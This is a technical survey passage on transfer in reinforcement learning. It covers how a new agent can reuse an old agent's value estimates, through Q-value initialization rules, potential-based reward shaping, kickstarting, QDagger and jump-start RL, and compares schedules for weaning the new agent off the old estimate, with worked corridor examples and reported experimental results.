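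Results vary much more when the task changes as well. Rusu and colleagues took agents trained on the basic versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway and tested them on the other official variants of each game, which have features such as invisible aliens, a narrower paddle or thicker traffic. There were 72 environments in all, including the basic versions. In most variants, fine-tuning the old agent for 10 million steps gave better scores than using it unchanged or training a new one from scratch for the same number of steps.

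In "Timed Breakout", the ball behaves as before but the screen shows a clock instead of the score. Without any further training, the old Breakout agent sometimes outscored agents that had trained on this variant for 200 million steps. On most other variants, the old agents did worse than agents trained on the variant itself. The modifications also interacted, so an agent's performance with each change separately did not predict its performance with several at once. The basic game was not always the best source, although the designers meant players to start there. These results come from the best three agents in each search over training settings, so an ordinary run would probably do less well.

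In *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) studied the learned features separately from the final estimates. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on three Atari games, copied the first two or four of its five layers into a new agent, and reset the rest. In Krull, the copied layers often made learning faster and raised the final score. In Berzerk, they brought no benefit, even when they came from a Berzerk agent. In River Raid, no agent with four copied and frozen layers learned a useful policy.

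The River Raid result is strange because some of those layers came from a successful River Raid agent, and a new agent could have matched its play by relearning only the final layer. Letting the copied layers continue to train reduced the harm, but the agent trained from scratch still learned faster and finished with a higher score. Transfer also depended on direction, since layers from Berzerk helped in Krull but not the reverse. Three games with three runs per setting are too few to establish which outcome is typical. However, *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks* (2021) starts from the premise that these networks transfer poorly.

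The old values can also prevent the new agent from collecting the data it needs. In *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks*, Ramaswamy and Senanayake (2024) trained a Q-network on a three-by-three grid with a goal cell and a penalty cell, then swapped the two cells and retrained it. When the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, its success rate settled at 0%. When it explored at random, the same network reached 100% after 9,390 episodes.

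Ramaswamy and Senanayake also retrained a network that had learned which action was best on the old task, but not the actions' values. With random exploration, it needed only 7,220 episodes, fewer than the network with accurate values. When the agent alternated between its own choices and an expert's, the network with accurate values was faster, needing 1,590 episodes compared with 3,320. They consider the episode counts similar overall and think the main advantage of reusing the old Q-values is more accurate estimates for the new task.

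### Starting values from many earlier tasks

In small tasks, an agent can store its Q-function as a table with one entry for each state and action. The designer can then set each starting value separately and combine the results of many old tasks. Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018), in *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that meets a series of tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The tasks share their states and actions but differ in their rewards or dynamics. Their rule, MaxQInit, starts each entry at the highest value it had in any task solved so far:

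Q_init(s,a) = max Q_M(s,a), over all solved tasks M

They chose the maximum because overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. An agent that overestimates an action will try it and lower the estimate, but one that underestimates the best action may never try it, leaving the estimate wrong.

R-Max and Delayed Q-learning are algorithms that turn this optimism into a guarantee. With high probability, they act clearly suboptimally on only a limited number of steps, and the limit grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the task. The guarantee requires starting values U(s,a) that are at least as high as the optimal Q-values. Without prior knowledge, the safe choice is the largest value possible in any task, which is the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ. Lower starting values keep the guarantee as long as they don't fall below the optimal ones, and they reduce the number of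 mistakes it allows. For Delayed Q-learning, that number is proportional to

Σ max(0, U(s,a) − V*(s))

where V* is the optimal value function of the new task and the sum runs over all states and actions.

Suppose the corridor's reward is at the right end in some tasks and at the left end in others, and reaching it ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no value can exceed 10. In a new task with the reward on the right, the sum is 73.1 if every entry starts at 10, and 0.19 if the agent has already solved one task of each kind and uses MaxQInit. All of the 0.19 comes from moving left in state 2, which earns the reward in the other kind of task. Averaging the two old tables would start moving right from state 3 at 0.81, below its true value of 0.9, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

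Abel and colleagues compared these choices on 11-by-11 grids with seven possible goals. An ordinary Q-learning agent did better starting from MaxQInit than from the average values or the largest possible value. The average values are those of the best policy for an agent that cannot learn during the task, but a learning agent also has to find out which goal it faces.

MaxQInit is optimistic only if the agent has already met the tasks with the highest values. If the rarest task has probability p, the agent misses it in t draws with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. To keep this below δ, Abel and colleagues require

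t ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

In one of their experiments, with 21 equally likely goals, the formula gives about 60 tasks for δ = 0.05. But it limits only the chance of missing one particular goal. The chance that at least one of the 21 never comes up in 60 tasks is about 70%, and the starting values near that goal may then be too low. Their theorem states that the values will be high enough for all states and actions at once, which would take more tasks than the formula gives. In practice, MaxQInit sped up learning even after 20 tasks.

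*Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a valid upper bound from a single old Q-function by adding a margin for the difference between the two tasks. The agent doesn't have to encounter every task first, but it needs a way to bound that difference.

Another weakness of the maximum is that a task the agent met once counts as much as one it meets every day. Mehimeh, Tang and Zhao (2023), in *Value function optimistic initialization with uncertainty and confidence awareness*, argue that this causes needless exploration when some tasks are rare. If the corridor's reward is on the left in only one task out of 100, MaxQInit still starts both moves from state 3 at 0.9. The averages, 0.90 for right and 0.73 for left, suit the other 99 tasks but mislead the agent in the rare one. Their method, UCOI, balances the maximum against the average and relies more on the average where the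 agent is more certain.

Mehimeh and Tang (2025), in *From Task Distributions to Expected Paths Lengths Distributions*, derived a different rule for tasks whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. If the goal is n steps away, the optimal value is about γⁿ⁻¹, so its logarithm changes linearly with the distance. If the distance is normally distributed across tasks, the values follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. For each Q-table entry, their rule, LogQInit, computes the mean μ and variance σ² of ln Q over the old tasks, then starts the entry at the distribution's median, exp(μ), or its mean, exp(μ + σ²/2).

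For example, suppose the goal was 1, 11 and 21 steps away in three old tasks. With γ = 0.9, the old values are 1, 0.35 and 0.12. MaxQInit starts at 1, and a plain average starts at 0.49. The median rule starts at 0.35, which is the correct value for the average distance. That is too low if the goal is closer, so the median rule lacks the guarantee, but its estimate is typically more accurate.

Mehimeh and Tang tested the rules on a 30-by-30 grid with goals scattered around one cell, using 100 old tasks. The median rule earned the highest average reward over 200 new tasks, except when the goals were so close together that all the rules gave similar starting values. MaxQInit did worst, but it had far fewer old tasks than the 767 its own condition required. The mean version of LogQInit came third, which Mehimeh and Tang attribute to too little exploration. This explanation is odd, because the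 mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median, and higher starting values should encourage exploration.

The best rule depends on the task. *Value Function Initialization for Knowledge Transfer and Jump-start in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mehimeh, 2025) compared the three rules inside DQN agents, using a method called DQInit. LogQInit did best when a car had to climb a hill for a single reward at the top. UCOI did best at balancing a pole, where the agent earns a reward at every step and the log-normal argument doesn't apply. The three rules performed similarly on a third task.

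Even good starting values mainly affect how fast an agent learns. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), an agent repeatedly revises a model of the hidden causes in its task. Copying Q-values from the matching states of the previous model changed how fast the agent learned, but not its final return. An agent also needs time to correct the values it starts with. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) switched tasks every 500,000 steps by changing which items the agent should collect. MaxQInit had access to all the tasks beforehand and outperformed plain DQN, but it didn't adapt immediately after each change.

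### Adding the old values to the rewards

An old value function can also enter through the rewards, as it did for the student in Czarnecki and colleagues' corridor that learned to walk right despite a misleading teacher. Potential-based reward shaping replaces each reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi), the potential, is a fixed function of the state. Here it is the old agent's V. The new agent can use any algorithm and any architecture.

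If Φ contains the corridor's optimal values, every move to the right has a shaped reward of exactly 0. A move to the left has a shaped reward of −0.154 from state 2, −0.171 from state 3 and −0.19 from state 4. A new agent therefore learns from its first wrong move, whereas without shaping it would receive no information until it first reached state 5. An agent that looked only one step ahead would go straight to the reward.

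In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

The +γΦ(s₁) cancels the −γΦ(s₁), the +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T). If the potential of the final state is 0, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). For a given starting state, this difference is the same for every policy, so the best policy is still the best. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows if Φ is bounded.

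Other bonuses don't have this property. Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 0.5 for every right move in the corridor and no penalty for left moves. Walking straight from state 3 to the reward is then worth 1.85, but pacing between states 3 and 4 forever is worth 2.63. A potential prevents this because, after discounting, returning to a state cancels the bonus from leaving it.

The condition on final states is easy to violate with a neural network. DQN's training target for the last step of an episode is just the reward, so training never corrects the network's output for the final state. Suppose the corridor had an exit beyond state 1 that ended the episode without a reward, and the old network output 2 for this exit. Leaving from state 1 would then have a shaped return of 1.07, compared with 0 for walking to the real reward. To prevent this, the programmer has to explicitly set the potential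 of final states to zero.

The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. A misleading potential makes good moves look bad at first, and the agent may need a lot of experience before the later rewards outweigh this effect.

In fact, shaping can be another way of choosing the starting values. Wiewiora proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (2003), for what Abel and colleagues call restricted conditions. Take one Q-learning agent that receives shaped rewards and has a table Q, and another that receives the original rewards and starts with Φ(s) added to every entry. For the same step, the second agent's Bellman error is

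r + γ max[Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, it can move outside the maximum. The result is

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

which is the first agent's Bellman error. Both agents therefore change the entry by the same amount, and their tables continue to differ by exactly Φ.

Suppose both agents in the corridor move left from state 3 and each corrects half of its error. Both lower their entry for that move by 0.0855, from 0 to −0.0855 for the agent with shaped rewards and from 0.9 to 0.8145 for the other. Both now prefer to move right from state 3.

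The result requires a fixed potential that is zero in final states, the same learning rate, and the same sequence of experience. The agents must also choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. This rules out an agent that chooses actions in proportion to their Q-values, but not one that usually takes the highest-valued action and sometimes moves at random, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state doesn't change their order.

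Mehimeh and Tang report that LogQInit did better than reward shaping with the average old values as the potential. By the equivalence, that kind of shaping amounts to starting from those averages when values are stored in a table. The experiment therefore compared two sets of starting values more than two mechanisms. Shaping was also at a disadvantage because a potential that depends only on the state gives all the actions in that state the same starting value, whereas LogQInit sets a separate one for each action.

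Loading old weights into a neural network isn't equivalent to shaping, because an update for one state changes the network's estimates for others. To get the same effect as shaping, an engineer would freeze the old value function, add its output to a new network's output, and train only the new network. The new network would learn the difference between the old values and the new Q-values.

### Shaped rewards in PPO

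The shaped reward has the same formula as the one-step error that PPO computes from its critic. If the old value function V replaces the critic and stays fixed, GAE is therefore a discounted sum of shaped rewards, as Schulman and colleagues point out:

Aₜ ≈ r′ₜ + γλr′ₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²r′ₜ₊₂ + …

This sum uses a discount of γλ, but the potential in each r′ is still discounted by γ. The intermediate potentials therefore cancel only when λ = 1. When λ is smaller, the terms that remain can bias PPO's updates if V is wrong.

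Suppose V contains the corridor's optimal values and the agent walks from state 3 to 4, back to 3, then to 4 and 5. The first move is correct, and the step back to 3 is a mistake. The shaped rewards are 0, −0.19, 0 and 0, so the estimated advantage of the first move is −0.171 with λ = 1, −0.162 with λ = 0.95, and 0 with λ = 0. When the old values are accurate, a small λ keeps the later mistake from counting much against the first move. When they are wrong, a small λ also reduces the influence of later rewards that could expose the error.

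PPO can also combine shaping with a critic of its own. If the critic W learns from the shaped rewards, the one-step error becomes

r + γ[Φ(s′) + W(s′)] − [Φ(s) + W(s)]

This is the advantage PPO would compute from the original rewards with Φ + W as its critic. If W starts near zero, PPO begins with the old values as its critic instead of an untrained one. W then learns the difference between the old values and those of the current policy. Once W is exact, the old values no longer affect the advantages. Rahman and Xue reduce the old estimate's weight on a fixed schedule, whereas here its influence falls only as fast as W learns to correct it.

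## How is the new agent weaned off the old estimate?

With shaped rewards, PPO's own critic gradually replaces the old values, but most other ways of reusing an old agent need an explicit rule for reducing its influence. The rule can depend on training time, the new agent's score, the number of visits to each state, or how far ahead the agent plans.

### Why permanent dependence is a problem

The harm depends on what the new agent takes from the old one. An old value estimate used only as a baseline takes computing time and may add some noise, while one used for bootstrapping can bias the new agent for as long as it stays in use. Having to imitate the old policy limits the new agent most directly, and most of the evidence on weaning comes from this case.

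Suppose one action earns 0.8 and another earns 1, and the old agent takes the worse one 90% of the time. The new agent maximizes its reward minus w times a penalty for differing from the old policy. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy, −Σ π_old(a) log π_new(a), which is smallest when the two policies agree. With w = 1, the optimal new policy under this objective takes the better action only 12% of the time. With w = 0.1 it's 59%, and with w = 0.01 it's 96%. More training doesn't change these figures, because they already maximize the penalized reward rather than the reward alone.

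Agarwal and colleagues add that a long project may replace its agent several times, and without weaning, each new agent would still depend on its predecessors.

### Schedules set by the clock

The simplest rule lowers the weight as training goes on, as Rahman and Xue did with old values in steps of 0.1 per million environment steps. They didn't compare that schedule with others. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made such a comparison for old policies. Their method, kickstarting, adds the cross-entropy penalty to an actor-critic agent's ordinary loss:

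L = L_RL + w H(π_old, π_new)

H is the cross-entropy, computed in the states that the new agent (the student) reaches by its own actions. The old agent (the teacher) can have any architecture, because the student needs only the teacher's action probabilities.

"Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports tests on 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, including mazes, foraging and memory tests. The teacher's image network had two convolutional layers and the student's had 15. On a scale where human performance is 100, the teacher scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames and a large agent trained from scratch scored 51.9. The table's middle column gives the area under each schedule, in billions of frames.

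| Weight w | Area | Student's final score |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 60.5 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 50.3 |
| 1 throughout | 10 | 41.2 |
| 2 throughout | 20 | 40.8 |

The total amount of imitation predicts the final score well. Students with an area of 1 or less reached about 60, while those with a constant weight barely passed their teacher and finished about 11 points below the agent trained from scratch. This is negative transfer, even though the teacher was competent. It would have been hard to notice early, because after one billion frames all eight students scored between 39 and 42, compared with 31 for the agent trained from scratch.

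Schmitt and colleagues also tuned the imitation weight with population-based training, in which many agents train in parallel, copy the network weights and settings of better ones, and make small random changes to the settings. The imitation weight became negligible after about two billion frames. The final score was 56.9, slightly below the best hand-made schedules, but nobody had to find a schedule by trial and error. When the student had a separate teacher for each task, the same procedure quickly dropped a teacher that had never learned its task, a game of laser tag.

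### Weaning a Q-network off an old policy

Since DQN has no explicit policy, Agarwal and colleagues turn its Q-values into action probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities favor the best action. Their QDagger loss is

L = L_TD − w Σₐ π_old(a|s) log π_new(a|s)

where L_TD is the squared Bellman error. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would push the student away from the teacher.) The student first trains with this loss on the teacher's recorded data, then on its own experience while w falls.

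The teacher in their experiments is a DQN agent, but it contributes a policy and data rather than a value estimate. In state 3 of the corridor, Q-values of 0.9 and 0.729 become probabilities of 85% and 15% at τ = 0.1. Q-values of 100.9 and 100.729 would give the same probabilities, so the student can't learn from them how much reward to expect.

Agarwal and colleagues compared QDagger with five existing methods on ten Atari games, with three runs per game. The teacher had trained for 400 million frames. Each student was a DQN agent that played for 10 million frames and lost access to the teacher after 6 million. They set the teacher's score to 1 and a random player's to 0. On this scale, a student trained from scratch reached about 0.39.

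| Method | Use of the teacher | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Its recorded steps join the student's training data | Slightly better than from scratch |
| Jump-start RL | It plays the first part of each episode | No better than from scratch |
| Offline pretraining | The student trains on its records before playing | About half the teacher's score, with little gain afterwards |
| Kickstarting | Imitation penalty during play | Dropped at weaning and didn't pass the teacher |
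| DQfD | Pretraining, then a different imitation penalty | Collapsed at weaning |
| QDagger | Pretraining, then the softmax penalty | Passed the teacher in 75% of runs |

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the drops at weaning happened because the imitation penalty had distorted the Q-values. The penalty in DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), for example, pushes the Q-value of the teacher's action above all others by a fixed margin, which Agarwal and colleagues set to 1 or 3. In state 3 of the corridor, the true Q-values of the two moves differ by 0.171, so a network can't satisfy both the margin and the Bellman equation. When the penalty is removed, the network has to relearn its values while using them to choose actions.

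The results for different training targets fit this explanation. Kickstarting's performance dropped most when the target used one observed reward before bootstrapping, because the distorted values then made up most of the target. With three observed rewards, the students recovered quickly. Using many more rewards slowed learning in general.

The weight in these experiments didn't follow a pure clock. For kickstarting, DQfD and QDagger alike, it was

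w = max(1 − student's score / teacher's score, 0)

until 6 million frames, and zero from then on. A student at 70% of the teacher's score would have gone from a weight of 0.3 to 0 at once, which may have made the drops worse. It can't explain why QDagger did better, because all three methods used the same rule. In a separate test with a larger student network, a fixed weight let the student pass the teacher but then level off, while QDagger's student kept improving.

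### Handing over control of the episode

Jump-start RL did badly on Atari, but its way of weaning avoids the conflict in the Q-values. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) lets the old policy act for the first h steps of each episode and the new agent for the rest. At first h covers almost the whole episode, so the new agent only has to learn the ending. Each time the two together score above a threshold, h shrinks, until the new agent plays from the beginning. The old policy influences which states the new agent sees but never appears in its loss.

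Uchendu and colleagues wanted to reuse a policy when no matching value function was available. To show why this is difficult, they gave a trained actor an untrained critic, whose poor estimates soon made the actor forget what it had learned.

Jump-start RL helped most when old data was scarce. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a medium-sized maze. With 100,000 recorded steps, the standard method scored 15.7 out of 100, and adding jump-start RL raised this to 81.5. With a million recorded steps, the scores were 92.4 without jump-start RL and 93.1 with it. On a simulated grasping task with 20 demonstrations, it raised the success rate from 0% to 91%.

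Agarwal and colleagues suggest that on Atari the student may never reach the states the teacher plays through, and so may never learn to correct its own mistakes. Their version also reduced the teacher's share by a fixed factor, or not at all, rather than waiting for the student to pass a threshold. Waiting can also slow learning. Uchendu and colleagues point out that a teacher that stands still in a maze could make learning slower than random exploration.

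### Schedules tied to the student's score

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, used the same score-based formula as Agarwal and colleagues, but without the cut-off at a fixed time. Their students were language models acting as agents in text-based household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, already trained on the tasks, guided one with 7 billion. The researchers removed the teacher permanently when the student's recent average score reached the teacher's.

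They first trained students from several stages of training for 15 more steps, with and without a teacher. The teacher helped less as the student caught up, and hurt once the student was ahead. They then compared complete schedules over 150 updates.

| Schedule | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Score-based | 69.7% |
| Linear decay over 20 updates | 68.3% |
| Linear decay over 40 | 59.6% |
| Linear decay over 60 | 63.3% |
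| Linear decay over 80 | 63.5% |
| Full weight for 80 updates, then none | 57.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that weaning the student according to its score works better than choosing a duration in advance. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because they evaluated each trained model three times instead of training several models per setting. Decay over 40 updates did worse than decay over either 20 or 60, so luck probably accounts for a few points, and the score-based rule's 1.4-point lead over the fastest linear schedule means little. The rule's real advantage is that it needed no search for a good duration. The evidence against never weaning is much stronger. On a broader set of tests, a student with a constant teacher weight averaged 39.1%, compared with 53.0% for one with no teacher.

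The formula also works only with positive scores. In the standard version of Mountain Car, the agent loses a point for every step, so a good teacher might score −110 and a beginner −200. The formula would then give the beginner a weight of zero, just when guidance would be most useful.

*RELAY* (2026) isolates the effect of removing the teacher by splitting one language-model run into branches with the same history. Over steps 360 to 390, the average gain was 5.06 points in the branch without a teacher and 2.88 in the branch that kept the teacher at full strength. Weakening the teacher or replacing it with a copy of the current student also helped, but less than removing it.

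Two other experiments with language models concern when to remove the teacher. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), removing the teacher at step 200 worked better than letting its weight reach zero only at the final step. A starting weight ten times higher kept rewards lower early in training. *RetireOPD* (2026) removes the teacher only when the student's success rate is high enough relative to the teacher's and their agreement has stopped improving, so that a brief fluctuation can't trigger removal.

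All these language-model experiments transfer policies. Their results support dropping the old policy early, but the same schedule may not suit an old value estimate used as a baseline, which doesn't pull the new agent towards any particular action.

### Counting visits

A single weight for the whole task has a weakness that Mehimeh points out in the work on DQInit. Many states matter only late in training, because the agent can't reach them earlier. By then the clock has run down, and the agent gets no help in exactly the places it knows least. DQInit therefore gives each state and action a weight of its own:

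Q_mix = K Q_new + (1 − K) Q_prior, with K = (N/m)ᵖ

N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in similar states, counted on a grid laid over the state space. K reaches 1 after m visits, and p determines how late the agent shifts from the old estimate to the new one.

Suppose an agent first reaches a state after 4.5 million steps, then returns and takes the same action every 10,000 steps. The table compares the old estimate's weight under Rahman and Xue's clock with its weight under DQInit's settings for Mountain Car (m = 100 and p = 10).

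| | Clock | Visit count |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 0.1 | 1 |
| After 50 visits | 0 | 0.999 |
| After 90 visits | 0 | 0.65 |
| After 100 visits | 0 | 0 |

A schedule based on the number of training steps can remove the old estimate when the agent has barely used it, or keep it for too long. For example, an action that the agent takes at the start of every 300-step episode reaches 100 visits within 30,000 steps, when the schedule still gives the old estimate its full initial weight of 0.5.

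Counting visits also has a flaw, because the old values affect which actions the agent tries. If Q_prior is too low for a good action, the agent avoids that action, N stays small, and the wrong value keeps its weight. If there are three actions and the agent moves randomly 1% of the time, it must visit the state about 30,000 times before it has tried the avoided action 100 times. A weight that decays with training time would have phased out the wrong value by then.

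Mehimeh uses the old values in DQN in three ways. The agent can choose the action with the highest Q_mix, add the squared difference between Q_mix and Q_new to its loss, or add a penalty for differing from the policy implied by Q_prior. The squared difference between Q_mix and Q_new equals (1 − K)² times the squared difference between the old and new values, so it fades as K rises. The penalty compares the agent with the fixed old values, so the visit count doesn't wean the agent off them.

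The old values came from 30 earlier versions of each task, with different physical properties. Mehimeh trained a table on a coarse grid alongside each network, then stored summary statistics of the tables instead of keeping the 30 networks. The statistics worked at least as well as the networks' own outputs.

Choosing actions by Q_mix alone gave new agents a strong start on all three tasks, but their performance often declined later. Adding the squared difference to the loss improved long-term results, probably because the network had already learned something from the old values by the time it took over. Adding the policy penalty instead of the squared difference worked in Mountain Car and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, but did poorly in CartPole. Combining all three methods gave the most stable results.

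Mehimeh compared this combination with jump-start RL and with imitating the average of the old policies. Jump-start RL did better at first in CartPole but lost its advantage as the old policy's influence faded. Imitation did about as well as DQInit in Mountain Car, converged to a worse policy in Acrobot, and learned slowly in CartPole. These tasks are small, but a four-dimensional grid with 20 divisions per dimension already has 160,000 cells, so a robot with dozens of joints would need a different way to decide which states are similar.

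The experiments also show that an agent can score well without being weaned off the old estimate. In CartPole, where the maximum score is 200, agents with m = 20 and p = 1 finished at 197, and agents with m = 100 and p = 10 finished at 193. But K averaged about 0.88 in the first group's final episodes and only 0.19 in the second's, so the second group was still relying mostly on the old table.

### Lengthening the planning horizon

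Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start the agent on a short-sighted version of the task and gradually make it plan further ahead. The old value function, which they call a heuristic and write h, stands in for the rewards beyond the agent's horizon. They change both the reward and the discount:

r′ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with a new discount of λγ

At λ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward and the old value of the next state, while at λ = 1 it faces the original task. In between, it discounts later rewards more heavily than in the original task, and the old values compensate for the reduction. The resulting return is what GAE would use if h were its fixed critic, so λ plays the same role in both. The agent stores its experience with the original rewards so that it can recalculate r′ whenever λ rises.

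With γ = 0.99, the original task has an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Setting λ = 0.95 shortens it to about 17, so the agent needs less experience to learn which actions are best. Potential-based shaping keeps the original discount, so the agent still has to connect its actions with rewards 100 steps away, even when the old values already show which actions are best.

The price is bias. Suppose the old agent learned the corridor when the reward was at the left end, on entering state 1, and it is now on the right. The old values of states 2, 3 and 4 are then 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With the final state's old value set to zero, a new agent in state 3 faces these optimal values:

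| λ | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The agent prefers the wrong direction until λ reaches about 0.46. Up to that point, more experience only makes it surer of the mistake.

An old value function can be very inaccurate without doing harm, as long as it ranks the states correctly. In the corridor, the random policy's values are all well below the optimal ones, but they lead the agent to the reward even at λ = 0. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that, in a chain of ten states, a random policy's values let the agent find the best policy at λ = 0.5. The values of a short-sighted policy didn't, even though that policy earned more from the starting state.

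They prove that the agent's shortfall from the best possible return is the sum of two parts. One is the regret from not having solved the easier task perfectly, and the other is the bias from having solved the wrong task. Adding a constant to h in every state changes neither. If h is within ε of the optimal values everywhere, apart from such a constant, the bias is at most

ε (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

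With γ = 0.99, the bound is 10,000ε at λ = 0 and about 35ε at λ = 0.95. It is loose, since the true bias at λ = 1 is zero, but it shows how quickly a longer horizon reduces the damage an old estimate can do.

Cheng and colleagues also show that it's better for h to be too low than too high, provided that in every state, looking one step ahead, some action seems worth at least what h predicts. The true value function of any policy meets this condition. With MaxQInit, it's better for the starting values to be too high, and the agent can correct those as it learns. But h stays fixed, so the states it overrates keep attracting the agent until λ has risen far enough.

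In their robot simulations, Cheng and colleagues saved 50 policies from earlier training runs, collected about 500,000 steps with them, and trained a network to predict the returns. The agents could also copy the recorded actions before they began learning. Over 30 runs per task, adding the network's predictions as a heuristic clearly sped up learning on two of the four tasks with frequent rewards. The gain on a running robot, HalfCheetah, was small, and the swimming robot may have settled on a worse policy. Agents learned more slowly with potential-based shaping than with the original rewards. Cheng and colleagues think this is partly because shaping changed the scale of the values, to which their algorithm was sensitive.

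The search for the best schedule suggests that weaning doesn't always help. On three of the five robot tasks, including one with a hand-written heuristic, the best λ hardly changed during training. For the hopping robot, Hopper, it stayed near 0.95, and performance fell when λ went above 0.98. The bias never disappeared in these runs, but within a limited number of steps it hurt performance less than learning to plan over the full horizon would have. Weaning helps when the new agent has enough experience left to improve on the old values, or when those values are bad enough to limit its performance.

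Cheng and colleagues also tried the method with PPO on the 16 Procgen video games. For each game, they saved 16 versions of a PPO agent during 8 million steps of training, recorded 12,000 steps with each, and fitted h to the returns. They then trained new PPO agents for 8 million steps, with λ rising from 0.99 to about 1 by the halfway point. Over 20 runs per game, the new agents learned faster than ordinary PPO on half of the games and about as fast on most of the others. Cheng and colleagues had fitted h to returns from a mixture of good and bad policies and used the same λ schedule for every game. They expect better results from adjusting λ during training to suit the quality of the old values.

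## Why can an old estimate fail to help even on the same task?

Old values helped some of Cheng and colleagues' robots only a little, even though the reward and dynamics had not changed. An old estimate can fail to help on the same task because it describes a policy that the new agent soon stops following, or because its numbers are on the wrong scale.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots that learn in two stages. The agent first trains offline on a fixed set of recordings, such as demonstrations by a human operator, then continues online by trial and error on the same task. Offline training can produce a Q-function as well as a policy, so the engineer has to decide whether to keep both for the online stage or only the policy.

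### The same policy with and without its Q-function

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and random Q-functions on six tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to lift a block, move a can into a bin, fit a nut onto a square peg, arrange two cubes, operate objects such as drawers and windows, or solve a "Lights Out" button puzzle. For each task, the researchers trained a policy to imitate between 10 and 100 recorded demonstrations. They then gave that policy to two agents, one with a Q-function trained on the recordings and the other with a random Q-function.

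Both agents learned with an off-policy algorithm called EXPO, which trains the main policy only by imitation. A small second policy learns to adjust the main policy's actions to raise their Q-values. At each step, the agent samples eight actions, adjusts them, and takes the action with the highest Q-value among the original and adjusted versions. Half of every training batch came from the original recordings.

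The pretrained Q-function helped little or not at all, and on several tasks the agent did worse with it. Where it gave a small early lead, the agent without it caught up. Dong and colleagues found the same result when they made 20 updates per environment step instead of one. It also held for RLPD, an algorithm that trains an ordinary actor and critic on equal shares of old and new data.

They explain this by the difference between the imitating policy's Q-function and the one the agent eventually needs. Suppose a robot is holding a peg slightly off center and can either push it in or pull back and realign it. The table gives the chance of success after each choice.

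| First action | If the old policy continues | If a better policy continues |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 40% | 95% |
| Pull back and realign | 70% | 90% |

Both columns are correct, but an agent that follows the old Q-function pulls back every time. It has to learn from its own attempts that pushing is now the better choice.

Dong and colleagues measured such disagreements with a score called preference accuracy. They trained ten agents to solve a task nearly every time and averaged their critics to get a reference. Then they compared pairs of actions in the same state, one from the imitating policy and one from a fully trained agent, and counted how often a Q-function rated the trained agent's action higher. They chose an imitating policy that already succeeded almost every time, so that a weak policy couldn't explain any disagreement. Its Q-function still differed from the reference, although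 the two ranked actions similarly.

That similarity is hard to reconcile with the explanation. If the old Q-function ranks most actions much as the final one does, it ought to be a better start than a random one. When both policies nearly always succeed, many of the remaining disagreements may be between actions that are about equally good. A simpler explanation, which fits at least as well, is that the agent with the random Q-function had the recordings in every batch, so it could quickly learn whatever the pretrained Q-function had learned from them. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, because both agents kept the recordings.

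### Recordings without mistakes

A Q-function can also be accurate for every recorded action but of little use for choosing among actions. Suppose the old agent in the five-state corridor always moved right. Its recordings support a value of 0.9 for moving right in state 3, but they contain no left moves. A neural network can fit them perfectly with an output that depends only on the state, which makes it a value function in effect. In state 3 it outputs 0.9 for both directions, so the estimated advantage of moving left is 0 instead of −0.171.

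When Dong and colleagues trained a Q-function on robot episodes from a single policy, it gave nearly the same value to every action in a state. Its values varied more when the episodes came from three policies. Uchendu and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that a value function needs both good and bad data to start well. The demonstrations for three of the six robot tasks were all successful.

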